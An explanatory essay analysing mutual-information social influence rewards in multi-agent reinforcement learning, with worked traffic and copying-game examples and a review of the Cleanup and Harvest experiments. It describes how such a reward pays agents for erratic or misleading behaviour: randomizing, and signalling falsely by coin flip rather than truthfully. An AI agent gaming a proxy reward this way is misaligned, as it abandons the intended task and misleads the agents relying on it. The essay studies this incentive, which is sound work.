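# Why mutual-information influence rewards favor high-entropy, erratic policies

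## Measuring one agent's influence on another in bits

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. When several agents share an environment, researchers have sometimes given one of them an extra reward for influencing another. They have measured this influence as mutual information, the average number of bits that the first agent's actions reveal about the second agent's behaviour. For example, a driver who swerves at random makes every driver nearby react, while one who holds a steady course gives them nothing to react to. The swerving driver therefore scores as more influential under this measure, even if the others would respond in exactly the same way to the steady driver if that driver ever swerved.

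*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) applies this measure to real traffic. The paper describes a neural network, trained on logged driving, that predicts one car's path both with and without knowledge of a second car's future path. If the second car is about to cut in front of the first, the first will have to slow down, so its predicted path shifts, and the size of the shift measures the influence of that manoeuvre. Averaging over all the paths the second car might take gives the mutual information between the two cars' futures, which Tolstaya and colleagues call the interactivity score. They used it to find interesting scenes in recordings and to decide which nearby cars to spend computing time on. Such a score creates an incentive to swerve only if a learning agent receives it as a reward, and none of these cars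 did.

A learning agent follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action it may take in a situation. Training shifts the policy toward actions that bring in more reward. Most rewards come from the task, like the points in a video game. An intrinsic reward is one the designer adds separately from the task. Below, the influencer is the agent rewarded for influence, and the responder is the agent whose behaviour ought to change.

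### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

The entropy of a random choice is the uncertainty about it before anyone sees the outcome. For a choice A with probabilities p(a),

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

A choice between two equally likely outcomes has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among ten equally likely outcomes has about 3.32 bits (Belikov, 2026, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*). A choice whose outcome is certain has an entropy of zero.

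Conditional entropy, H(B|A), is the average uncertainty that remains about B once A is known. Suppose that each second a driver either keeps to the lane or swerves, with equal probability. The follower, in the car behind, brakes at every swerve and, because traffic is heavy, in half of the seconds without one. These probabilities of braking, given what the car in front does, are the follower's response rule. Overall, the follower brakes in three seconds out of four, so H(B) = 0.811 bits. Someone who can see the car in front has no uncertainty about the follower's action in a second with a swerve and 1 bit of uncertainty in a second without one. The two cases are equally likely, so H(B|A) = 0.5 bits.

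Mutual information is I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A), which is 0.311 bits here. Seeing the car in front reduces uncertainty about the car behind by that much, on average, each second.

Mutual information stays the same when A and B are swapped, so it cannot show who influences whom, or whether either influences the other at all. If two drivers brake when, and only when, a light is red, and it is red half the time, their actions share 1 bit even though neither driver affects the other. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, therefore require a causal reading, which means either setting A from outside and observing B, or ruling out any common cause and any effect of B on A. Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|s), partly meets this requirement by holding the situation s fixed. Once s includes the colour of the light, neither driver's braking is uncertain, and the score falls from 1 bit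 to zero.

Conditional mutual information has two equivalent forms, both of which Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, set out:

I(A;B|s) = H(A|s) − H(A|B,s) = H(B|s) − H(B|A,s).

Let A be the influencer's action and B the responder's. In the first form, H(A|s) is how unpredictable A is in situation s, and H(A|B,s) is how unpredictable A remains once B is also known. Entropy over a finite set of actions cannot be negative, so the score cannot exceed H(A|s). If the influencer's action is certain, the score is zero.

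In the second form, H(B|s) is how varied the responder's behaviour is when the influencer's action is unknown, and H(B|A,s) is the part of that variety which the influencer's action does not explain. The score is high when the responder does many different things overall but reacts predictably to each of the influencer's actions. The influencer's unpredictability still affects the score, because how much the responder's behaviour varies depends on how much the influencer's does. This form makes that dependence harder to see, so the measure looks like one of control.

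The traffic example illustrates both forms. The rows below differ only in the share of seconds in which the driver in front swerves, and the follower's response rule stays the same.

| Seconds with a swerve | H(A\|s) | H(A\|B,s) | H(B\|s) | H(B\|A,s) | I(A;B\|s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.689 | 0.811 | 0.5 | 0.311 |
| 60% | 0.971 | 0.649 | 0.722 | 0.4 | 0.322 |
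| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A driver who swerves every second forces the follower to brake continually but still scores zero, because violent driving scores above zero on this measure only if it is also unpredictable.

One more quantity makes it possible to score a single action instead of a whole policy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

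D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from Q is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as P puts weight on outcomes that Q makes unlikely. For a swerve, P is the follower's behaviour given the swerve (certain braking), and Q is the follower's behaviour averaged over everything the driver in front does (braking three times in four). The divergence is log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits. The same calculation for a second without a swerve gives 0.208 bits. Weighted by how often each action occurs, the two values average 0.311 bits, which is again the mutual information. A designer can therefore reward each action by its divergence, and the expected reward will equal the mutual information.

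The distribution Q is the reference response, the behaviour we compare with the responder's actual reaction. Here Q is an average over the influencer's own policy, which also explains why the steady driver's influence is zero. If the driver in front never swerves, the follower's average behaviour is its behaviour behind a car that keeps its lane. P and Q are then the same, however strongly the follower would have reacted to a swerve.

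### What an agent could cause and what it does cause

Information theory calls any rule that assigns output probabilities to each input a channel, and the follower's response rule is one. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that one can obtain by choosing the best distribution over inputs:

C = max over p(a) of I(A;B).

For the traffic example, the capacity is 0.322 bits, which a driver reaches by swerving in 60% of seconds. The capacity is the maximum over every way of driving in front, so it depends only on the follower and is the same for the steady driver as for the erratic one.

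In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv applied this idea to a single agent in its surroundings. They defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has zero empowerment. In their simplest example, an agent on an open grid senses its own position and can move in four directions or stay put. After one step it can be in any of 5 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. After two steps it can be in any of 13, which gives log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits. When they added a box that the agent could see and push, five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because the agent could also determine where the box ended up.

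Designers of adaptive systems had to invent and adjust a separate utility function for each case, and Klyubin and colleagues wanted one that would work for any body in any environment. They summarized their idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Their examples were Othello players who seek positions with many available moves, and people who want money before knowing what they will spend it on.

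Empowerment in this sense measures what an agent could do, which Klyubin and colleagues warned generally differs from the change the agent actually inflicts. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) distinguishes the action an agent takes, which moves it to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment, from the probing sequences used to calculate each state's value, which the agent never carries out. A driver who maximized empowerment would therefore look for a stretch of road from which many manoeuvres remained possible. The driver could then drive along it steadily, because the 60% rate of swerving would exist only in the calculation.

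In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) study a robot that is meant to preserve a person's power to act. They use the action distribution that maximizes mutual information, which defines empowerment, only to score the state, and they don't claim that the person acts that way. The information that the person's actual behaviour passes on to later events can never exceed empowerment, and it can be zero even when empowerment is large. Belikov uses the term on-policy empowerment for the corresponding quantity in a learning agent, which is the mutual information between its actions and next states under the policy it actually follows.

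The original paper could still confuse readers, because Klyubin and colleagues remarked that the maximizing distribution can also be interpreted as the one an agent should follow to inject as much information as possible into its sensors. A driver who followed that distribution would swerve in 60% of seconds.

### Why designers wanted a reward for influence

Task rewards are often sparse or hard to write. An agent that has to carry out a long, exact sequence of actions before it scores any points may never learn. The usual fix is to add intermediate rewards by hand, but Aubret and colleagues note that this takes expert knowledge and often introduces unexpected errors. An intrinsic reward built from mutual information needs no description of the task.

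Researchers who wanted agents to cooperate had either written social rewards for one particular environment, such as a penalty for eating more than a fair share in a foraging game, or let each agent see the others' rewards. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) argued that these assumptions prevent designers from training agents independently across many environments. They proposed rewarding agents for influencing other agents' actions instead. Two agents that move an object together must influence each other a good deal, they argued, so influence seemed a reasonable proxy for coordination. They conceded that an agent might also influence another without cooperating. The basic form of their reward does not require access to the other agent's rewards, but it does require the other agent's policy during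 training, to compute how that agent would have responded to a different action. In a later version, the influencer instead learns to predict the other agents by watching them.

Designers have continued to use this idea. In *Wanting to be Understood* (2025), each of two agents earns a reward for the mutual information between its recent actions and what it then observes of the other agent, and another for the mutual information between what it observes of the other and what it does next. The agents estimate both quantities from a rolling record of recent behaviour.

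*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) observes that the single-agent formula for empowerment does not extend directly to several interacting agents. This is partly because the channel now depends on another agent's policy, which may itself be changing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues address this by holding the robot's policy fixed and averaging over its actions.

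Jaques and colleagues describe their reward as a social form of empowerment, and they say that to the extent it approximates mutual information, the influencer has empowerment over the responder's actions. The two measures are related, but the reward omits the 2005 definition's maximum over hypothetical actions and uses only the actions that the influencer's policy produces. In the road example, the steady driver and the erratic driver have the same capacity to affect the follower, 0.322 bits. When influence is measured from their actual driving, the steady driver's figure falls to zero, and if the follower's response rule stays the same, the steady driver can raise it only by driving less predictably.

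## A copying game: why randomizing raises the score

In the traffic example, the follower's reaction is certain after a swerve but a coin flip after steady driving, so the driver's two actions differ in both the reaction they produce and how predictable it is. A more symmetrical game isolates the effect of randomness. On each turn, the influencer goes left or right. The responder sees this, then goes the same way 90% of the time and the other way otherwise. Nothing carries over between turns, so the influencer's policy is a single number, p, the probability of going left.

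The responder goes left with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which simplifies to 0.1 + 0.8p. Someone who has seen the influencer's move still faces a 90/10 uncertainty about the responder, and the entropy of a 90/10 choice is 0.469 bits. If h(x) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities x and 1 − x, the mutual information is

I(p) = h(0.1 + 0.8p) − 0.469.

| Influencer goes left (p) | Responder goes left | H(A) | H(B) | H(B\|A) | I(A;B) |
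|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.469 | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.211 |
| 99% | 89.2% | 0.081 | 0.494 | 0.469 | 0.025 |
| 100% | 90% | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

The responder follows the same rule in every row. It would copy a right turn with 90% probability whether the influencer turned right half the time or had never turned right before. Only the influencer's randomness changes, and as it disappears, the score falls from 0.531 bits to zero.

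An influencer that always goes left makes the responder go left 90% of the time, the most this responder allows, yet it scores zero. An influencer that flips a coin scores higher, even though the responder then goes left half the time, as it might have done alone. Mutual information measures how much an observer could learn about the influencer's move by watching the responder, and if the influencer always makes the same move, there is nothing to learn. The score is also the same whether the influencer picks its moves by coin flip or by something only it can see, a distinction that matters in the Cleanup game.

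### What each action earns

Jaques and colleagues pay their reward action by action, as the divergence D_KL[p(b|a) ‖ p(b)] of the responder's reaction from the reference response. In the copying game the two actions earn these amounts, in bits:

| p | Reward for left | Reward for right | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 90% | 0.036 | 1.786 | 0.211 |
| 99% | 0.0005 | 2.437 | 0.025 |
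| 100% | 0 | 2.536, if it ever occurred | 0 |

Take the row for 90%. The reference response is 82% left and 18% right. After a left turn the responder goes left 90% of the time, which is close to 82%, so the divergence is small:

0.9 log₂(0.90/0.82) + 0.1 log₂(0.10/0.18) = 0.121 − 0.085 = 0.036.

After a right turn the responder goes right 90% of the time, against 18% in the reference:

0.9 log₂(0.90/0.18) + 0.1 log₂(0.10/0.82) = 2.090 − 0.304 = 1.786.

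When p = 90%, the responder's reaction to left turns makes up nine tenths of the reference. Its reaction to a left turn is therefore compared mostly with itself, while its reaction to a right turn is compared mostly with its reaction to left turns. At p = 10% the two figures swap, so left earns 1.786 bits and right earns 0.036. Since the responder treats the two directions alike, the difference in reward comes only from how rare each turn is.

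Jaques and colleagues chose to reward single actions because they expected an agent to learn more easily which of its actions have high influence. In the copying game the two actions sway the responder equally, yet at p = 90% one of them earns about fifty times as much as the other. They also found that the reward worked about as well with other measures of the difference between the two distributions, including the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. At p = 90% it gives 0.010 bits for left and 0.421 for right, so the rare action again scores higher. This happens because every such measure compares against the same reference response, which depends on the influencer's policy. If the influencer's policy did not determine the reference, an influencer that always went left could score above zero.

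### The general result for one step

The same reasoning works for any number of actions and responses. The influencer's policy takes action a with probability π(a), and the response rule r(b|a), which stays fixed as the policy changes, gives the probability of response b to action a. The reference response is q(b) = Σ π(a) r(b|a), summed over actions. The reward for action a is D(a), the divergence of r(·|a) from q, so I = Σ π(a) D(a).

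The mutual information is concave in the policy, which means that a mixture of two policies scores at least as much as the average of their separate scores. The proof uses the second form from the previous section:

I = H(B) − Σ π(a) H(B|A = a).

With the response rule fixed, each H(B|A = a) is a constant, so the sum is linear in the policy. The reference q is also linear in the policy, and entropy is a concave function of a distribution, so H(B) is concave in the policy. Subtracting the linear sum from H(B) therefore leaves a concave function. *The channel capacity of the ribosome* (2023) relies on this standard fact about channels to calculate a capacity in molecular biology.

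In the copying game, the policies p = 90% and p = 10% each score 0.211 bits. An influencer that flips a coin before every turn to choose between them goes left half the time overall and scores 0.531 bits. Mixing policies adds randomness, and if the response rule is fixed, the mixture never scores below the average of the original policies' scores. This property, called concavity, also means that a policy is optimal if no small change can improve it.

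How the score responds to a small change follows from differentiating I with respect to π(a):

∂I/∂π(a) = D(a) − log₂ e.

The two terms come from two effects. Raising π(a) makes the influencer collect D(a) more often, which gives the first term. It also shifts q toward the responses that a draws, and this changes the reward for every action. Weighted by how often each action a′ occurs, these changes add up to

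Σ π(a′) ∂D(a′)/∂π(a) = −log₂ e · Σ q(b) r(b|a)/q(b) = −log₂ e,

where the first sum runs over actions and the second over responses. The result, about −1.44 bits, is the same for every action. Because probabilities sum to one, the influencer can make one action more likely only by making others less likely, and a constant that all actions share cancels out. Moving a small probability δ from action a′ to action a therefore changes the score by about δ[D(a) − D(a′)]. At p = 90% in the copying game, moving one percentage point from left to right should gain 0.01 × (1.786 − 0.036), or 0.0175 bits. The exact gain is 0.0172.

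The cancellation matters for learning. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, make an action more likely when it brings in more reward than expected. They treat each reward as a number handed over by the environment and take no account of the fact that this one depends on the policy. One might hope that the oversight would break the link to mutual information. It doesn't, because the neglected part is the same for every action. Suppose the policy assigns each action a preference θ(a) and makes π(a) proportional to e raised to that preference, as neural-network policies usually do. The gradient is then

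∂I/∂θ(a) = π(a) [D(a) − I],

and on average an ordinary policy-gradient update follows it. Actions that earn more than the current average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. At p = 90% right earns 1.786 bits against an average of 0.211, so the influencer learns to go right more often. As right becomes more common its reward falls, while the reward for left rises. Learning continues until all the actions in use earn the same.

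The one exception, due to the factor π(a), is an influencer that never goes right. It never receives the 2.536 bits that a right turn would bring, so it can't learn to go right. This fixed point is unstable, because at p = 99% the influencer still goes right about 1% of the time and earns 2.437 bits when it does. Trained agents seldom reach exact certainty anyway. Jaques and colleagues gave all their agents, including those without the influence reward, a small separate bonus for entropy, which discourages fully deterministic policies.

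According to their supplement, whether a trained policy comes to approximate the mutual information "depends on the learning dynamics." The derivation above settles the question for a single step and a fixed response rule, but it does not cover a responder that is itself learning, because r then changes as the influencer trains. If the responder learned to disregard an erratic influencer, erratic behaviour would no longer be rewarded.

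### The condition for channel capacity

Equal rewards among the actions in use are not quite enough to identify the best policy. The always-left influencer meets that condition trivially, since its only action earns zero. The full condition, a form of what optimization theory calls the Kuhn-Tucker condition, also covers actions that the policy leaves out. Nakagawa, Takei and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of the Convergence Speed of the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm*, state it as follows for a policy π and some constant C:

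- D(a) = C for every action with π(a) > 0;
- D(a) ≤ C for every action with π(a) = 0.

A policy achieves the channel capacity if and only if it meets both requirements, and C then equals the capacity. The always-left policy fails because the unused right turn would earn 2.536 bits, while the left turn earns zero. At p = 50%, both actions earn 0.531 bits, so this is the capacity of the copying responder. The same condition explains the 60% swerving rate in the traffic example. At 50%, a second of swerving earns twice as much as a second of steady driving, so a learning driver would swerve more. At 60%, both earn 0.322 bits, which is the capacity, so the driver has no reason to change.

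Communication engineers have long had a method for finding this distribution. *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm* (2024) traces it to Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut, who introduced it in the 1970s. The method starts from any distribution that uses every input. It multiplies each input's probability by 2 to the power of D(a), with D(a) in bits, rescales the results so that they sum to one, recomputes the divergences and repeats. Starting from p = 90%, the copying game goes through these steps:

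| Step | p | I (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 0.211 |
| 1 | 72.8% | 0.433 |
| 2 | 59.2% | 0.515 |
| 3 | 53.4% | 0.529 |

The score never falls between steps, and it converges to the capacity. *Geometry of EM and related iterative algorithms* (2022) describes this as a general property of Arimoto's method.

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm closely resembles a learning agent. *A Bregman Proximal Perspective on Classical and Quantum Blahut-Arimoto Algorithms* (He, Saunderson and Fawzi, 2023) explains that the algorithm is a special case of mirror descent, a generalization of gradient descent that can measure distances between probability distributions by relative entropy instead of straight-line distance. This version multiplies each probability by the exponential of the step size times the gradient. Setting the step size to one and inserting the derivative above gives the Blahut-Arimoto update,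 because the constant disappears in the rescaling. Both the algorithm and the learning agent raise the probability of whatever currently has the largest divergence, but the agent works from noisy samples and usually takes much smaller steps.

An engineer looks for the capacity-achieving distribution because a sender must vary its signals to transmit messages, and this distribution is the most efficient way to vary them. The influencer in the copying game has no message to send, but its reward leads it to the same distribution.

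### Which actions are worth varying

In the copying game, the best policy is also the most random one. The same is true in a case Belikov describes, where an agent sends messages from a fixed alphabet to a partner that gives each message its own predictable reply. The sender earns the most by choosing messages uniformly at random, and the maximum is the logarithm of the alphabet's size. With eight messages, that would be 3 bits per exchange, even if the messages were meaningless. Belikov derives this from the formula and does not report training agents to do it. Both cases depend on every action drawing an equally reliable and distinct response. Without that condition, the best policy can be far from uniform.

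Suppose the influencer can go left by a short step or a long one, and the responder treats the two alike. Only the total probability of going left affects the score, and the best total is still 50%. The influencer can divide that 50% between the two steps in any proportion, or use only one of them. A uniform policy over the three actions goes left two thirds of the time and scores 0.479 bits instead of 0.531, even though its entropy, 1.585 bits, is the highest possible with three actions. Nakagawa and colleagues prove that a channel has a single best input distribution, assuming that no input's response distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. Duplicate actions break this assumption, so many policies earn the same maximum influence reward, with entropies ranging from 1 to 1.5 bits.

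The highest-scoring policy may never use an action whose effect is unreliable. Suppose the responder always copies a left or right move, but flips a coin between the two when the influencer stands still. If the influencer goes left and right equally often and never stands still, each move earns 1 bit. Standing still would earn zero, because a coin flip matches the responder's average behavior under this policy. The policy therefore meets the capacity condition. A uniform policy over the three actions scores only 0.667 bits, because it stands still a third of the time and earns nothing on those turns.

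How noisy an action can be before it drops out depends on what else the influencer can do. Nakagawa and colleagues work through three channels, each with three inputs and three outputs. In all of them the first two inputs each produce their own output 80% of the time and split the remainder evenly between the other two outputs. Only the third input changes:

| How often the third input produces its own output | Best share for the third input |
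|---|---|
| 50% | 13.8% |
| 40% | 0 |
| 30% | 0 |

In every row the third input is less reliable than the other two. At 50% reliability it still belongs in the best policy, because it produces the third output half the time, and that output would otherwise appear only 10% of the time. Seeing the third output is therefore good evidence that the third input was used. Using the third input occasionally raises the score from 0.447 to 0.466 bits, but using all three inputs equally would lower it to 0.436. The 40% row is at the boundary, where the third input would score almost exactly as much as the others. There the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm phases it out very slowly, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N after N steps instead of exponentially. A learning agent that follows the same gradient could presumably keep using such a useless action for a long time.

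At the other extreme, the responder ignores the influencer. Its behaviour after each action is the same as its average behaviour, so every D(a) is zero, and the score is zero under any policy. The reward therefore favours neither erratic nor steady policies.

The measure therefore favours variety only among actions whose effects on the responder an observer could distinguish. Unlike mutual information, an entropy bonus would also reward the influencer for alternating between its two ways of going left, for standing still, and for moving at random in front of a responder that ignores it.

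### Adding a task reward

Designers rarely train an agent on an influence reward alone. Jaques and colleagues use the sum αe + βc, where e is the task reward, c is the influence reward, and the designer chooses the weights α and β. Any randomness that the influence reward encourages then lowers the expected task reward, because some of the actions the agent mixes in are worse for the task.

Suppose that in the copying game the influencer earns 1 point for going left and nothing for going right, with α = 1. Its average total per turn is p + βI(p). Moving a small probability δ from left to right costs δ points and gains about βδ[D(right) − D(left)]. The influencer does best to keep moving probability to the right until the two are equal, which happens when

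β[D(right) − D(left)] = 1.

The bracket is largest for the first departures from steady behaviour, at 2.536 bits, and shrinks to zero at p = 50%. If β is less than 1/2.536, or about 0.394, even the first right turn costs more than it brings in, and the best policy goes left every time. Above that value the influencer randomizes to a degree that depends on β:

| β | Best p | Task points per turn | I (bits) | Total |
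|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 93.7% | 0.937 | 0.141 | 1.008 |
| 1 | 75.5% | 0.755 | 0.407 | 1.162 |
| 2 | 63.3% | 0.633 | 0.498 | 1.629 |

At β = 1, the influencer gives up nearly a quarter of its task reward in exchange for 0.407 bits. At β = 0.5, it goes right on about one turn in sixteen, which raises the total by less than 0.01 points. Training noise could easily hide such a small gain, so a real agent with this weight might stay close to p = 100% or wander around the optimum.

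Only the ratio of the task penalty to β affects the best policy. If a right turn loses c points instead of 1, the influencer randomizes whenever c is less than 2.536β. When left and right are equally good for the task, c is zero, and any positive β makes turning right half the time the best policy. The task reward can therefore restrain randomness only when it favors one action over another. Early in training on a task with sparse rewards, an agent has little evidence that one action is better than another, so the task reward restrains randomness least at that stage.

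The threshold of 0.394 applies only to this game. In the best-performing settings that Jaques and colleagues report, β ranges from 0.146 to 4.825, but the effect of such a weight depends on how reliably the responders react and on how many points each action gives up at that moment. Information theorists face a similar difficulty when they calculate the capacity of a channel whose inputs use energy. They usually maximize information minus a weighted energy term, and He and colleagues point out that it is not clear how to choose the weight that will produce a given energy budget. Likewise, a designer who sets β decides how many points a bit is worth, but learns how much randomness results only by working out or observing the policy.

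Future influence can limit randomness in the same way as a task reward. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (Tiomkin and Tishby, 2017) extends the Blahut-Arimoto method to the information that passes from an agent's actions to the states of its environment over many steps. In the solution, the probability of an action depends partly on how well the next state reveals that the agent took it, as in the one-step case, and also on how much information the agent can expect to pass on from that state onward.

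In a two-turn version of the copying game, the responder stays for the second turn if the influencer goes left on the first and leaves if it goes right. The task itself gives no reward, so the influencer's total reward is the sum of its influence scores. On the second turn, the influencer has no reason to keep the responder around, so its best policy is to flip a coin, which earns 0.531 bits. Going left on the first turn therefore carries a bonus of 0.531 bits, and the best first-turn policy is to go left about 64% of the time instead of 50%.

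## The social influence reward in Cleanup and Harvest

The responder in the copying game follows a fixed rule. Jaques and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2019) tested the influence reward with responders that learned alongside the influencer, in two games where five agents gather apples. An earlier version, *Intrinsic Social Motivation via Causal Influence in Multi-Agent RL* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), describes the reward in more detail. Groups trained with the reward gathered more apples. The influencer whose movements they describe most closely spent much of its time standing still, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this reward favours erratic behaviour.

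### How the program scores an action

At each step of the game, the program scores the influencer as follows:

1. The influencer takes an action a. In the first experiment the responder receives this action as an input before it acts, and its network gives a probability for each of its own possible actions b.
2. The program swaps a for another action ã that the influencer could have taken. It leaves the rest of what the responder sees and remembers unchanged, and runs the responder's network again. It repeats this for other alternatives.
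3. It averages the resulting probabilities, weighting each alternative by the probability that the influencer would have taken it. This average is the reference response.
4. It pays the influencer the divergence of the responder's actual probabilities from the reference response, summed over all responders.

If z stands for the responder's view and memory, the reward from one responder is

c = D[ p(b|a,z) ‖ Σ p(ã|z) p(b|ã,z) ],

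where the sum runs over the alternatives ã. The influencer's total reward adds this to the points from the game, with the weights α and β of the previous section.

In the traffic example these rewards averaged out to the mutual information. The general argument takes two lines. By definition,

I(A;B|z) = Σ p(a,b|z) log₂ [ p(a,b|z) / (p(a|z) p(b|z)) ],

summed over both actions. Writing p(a,b|z) as p(a|z) p(b|a,z) cancels p(a|z) inside the logarithm and leaves

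I(A;B|z) = Σ p(a|z) D[ p(b|a,z) ‖ p(b|z) ].

Each divergence in this sum is the reward for one action, and p(a|z) is how often the influencer takes it. Jaques and colleagues also tried scoring only the response the responder actually made, as log₂ [p(b|a,z)/p(b|z)], which has the same average. That version worked best in one of their two games, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence worked best in the other.

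The counterfactual alternatives count only if the influencer might take them, because an action it would never take has a weight of zero. The incentive to randomize therefore remains, as in the copying game.

The weights also cap what any single action can earn. The reference response already contains the actual response with weight p(a|z), so the ratio inside the logarithm can never exceed 1/p(a|z), and

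c ≤ log₂ [1/p(a|z)].

An action that the influencer takes 90% of the time earns at most 0.152 bits, however much it affects the responder. The maximum is 3.32 bits for an action it takes 10% of the time and zero for an action it always takes.

Jaques and colleagues built a small test to check that the reward works. One agent is shut in a box. A second agent can open the box with a special action, or ignore it and eat apples, which never run out. After ordinary training, the second agent opened the box in 0% of trajectories. With the influence reward, it did so in 88%, usually within the first few steps. In the trajectory they plot, its influence reward jumped when the box opened.

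The jump shows that the reward identifies an action with a large effect. Given the cap, it also shows that the agent still gave other actions a fair probability at that moment, since an agent certain to open the box on that step would have received no influence reward for it. The timing varied between trajectories, but we can't tell from the test whether the influence reward kept it variable or training had not settled it. The agent also had a steadier reason to open the box, because a freed agent can react to whatever the influencer does next, like the responder that stays for the second turn of the copying game. Opening the box happened to help the other agent, but as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* points out, the reward counts an effect on others whether or not it benefits them.

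### Two games and three experiments

In both games, an agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects. It can also fire a beam, which loses it 1 point and takes 50 points from any agent it hits. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river, and an agent can't pick apples while it cleans. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so a group that picks too quickly ends up with a bare field. Each agent does better by leaving the cleaning or restraint to others, but all of them do better if enough agents cooperate.

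Jaques and colleagues gave each of the five agents its own network and trained every design with five random seeds. They compared the influence agents with standard agents and with an ablated version, which had the same design but no influence reward. The ablated version matters because extra inputs or a larger network might improve an agent's play even without the reward.

In the first experiment, some agents act first, and the others see their actions before acting. Only the agents that act first can be influencers. The best settings had one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest. In the ablated version, agents still saw the actions of those that acted first, but no agent earned a reward for influence.

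The second experiment added messages. At every step, each agent sent one symbol, which every other agent received on the next step. The vocabulary had nine symbols in the best Cleanup setting and seven in Harvest. The influence reward was used to train only the part of the network that chose symbols. A separate part chose the agent's moves and was trained only on the reward for collecting apples.

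The third experiment tested the version of the reward that needs no access to the other agents' networks. Each agent trained a model to predict the others' next actions from their current actions and what it could see itself, then used these predictions to estimate its own influence. It received the reward only for influencing agents within its view, whose actions it was likely to predict more accurately. Jaques and colleagues noted that this could encourage agents to stay close together. The ablated agents trained the same model but received no influence reward.

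The final rewards below are totals for the group. Inequity aversion is an earlier method that penalizes an agent when its rewards differ too much from the rest of the group's, so agents must be able to see everyone's rewards.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, visible actions | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence, messages | 166 | 951 |
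| Influence, learned models | 392 | 588 |

Influence agents beat the standard agents in all six comparisons and also beat the ablated versions. Compared with inequity aversion, the design with learned models did better only in Cleanup, while the other two designs did better only in Harvest. The ranking of the influence agents against their baselines did not change when Jaques and colleagues multiplied the group's reward by a measure of how equally the agents shared it.

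These totals show that the influence reward didn't make agents useless, but they are a poor test of whether an influencer moved erratically. In Harvest they could even hide it, because an agent that wanders without picking apples leaves more of them to grow back. Jaques and colleagues found a version of this problem in some seeds, where one agent never learned to collect apples and the group's total rose because one fewer agent was overharvesting. They discarded those seeds, which might also have removed a completely erratic influencer, although nothing in their account suggests that it did.

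The influence weight also increased gradually during training. By the time it reached its full value, the agents may already have learned which actions earn points, and so would have lost points by moving at random. The best Cleanup setting for messages was an exception, with almost no phasing-in.

### The influencer that stood still

In a case study from the first experiment, the Cleanup influencer crossed the map only when it was chasing an apple and otherwise stood still. When the influencer moved, another agent could therefore infer that there was an apple outside its own field of view. Jaques and colleagues describe a second moment of high influence, in which an agent has been cleaning the river and cannot see whether apples have grown, but the influencer can see the whole apple patch. When the influencer turns left, away from the patch, the cleaner learns that no apples have appeared.

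The score depends on how predictable an agent is given z, so an agent can score well even if it mostly stands still. A person who could see the apples would have foreseen every move this influencer made, but the responder could not see them and so could not predict the moves. The influencer did not need to act randomly, because the apples already made its moves unpredictable to the responder.

Suppose that a hidden patch contains an apple in 5% of steps, that only the influencer can see it, and that the influencer moves when, and only when, there is one. Suppose too that the responder heads for the patch whenever the influencer moves and otherwise goes on cleaning. The responder's action then reveals the influencer's exactly, so the mutual information equals the entropy of a 5/95 choice:

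0.05 log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 log₂(1/0.95) = 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286 bits.

If the influencer instead decided whether to move by flipping a coin, and the responder kept following mechanically, the score would be 1 bit. That is more than three times the score for truthful signalling, though a truthful influencer that rarely moves still collects some reward. The rewards for single actions also favor moving. Under truthful signalling, a move earns 4.32 bits and a step of standing still earns 0.07, so a learning influencer has a strong reason to move more often than the apples warrant.

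This account depends on z excluding the influencer's own view, but Jaques and colleagues define z in two ways. Their formula for the basic reward conditions on the responder's view and memory. One version of their supplement does the same, but in another, z represents "all relevant" background variables.

Both definitions of z give the same p(b|a,z), because the responder's network takes in only its own view, its memory and the influencer's action. But adding the influencer's view to z does change p(a|z), the probability of the influencer's action. Once z includes the apples, the action of an influencer that moves exactly when it sees one is certain given z, so by the cap it earns zero. Under this definition, an influencer can earn reward only when its own view leaves more than one action possible.

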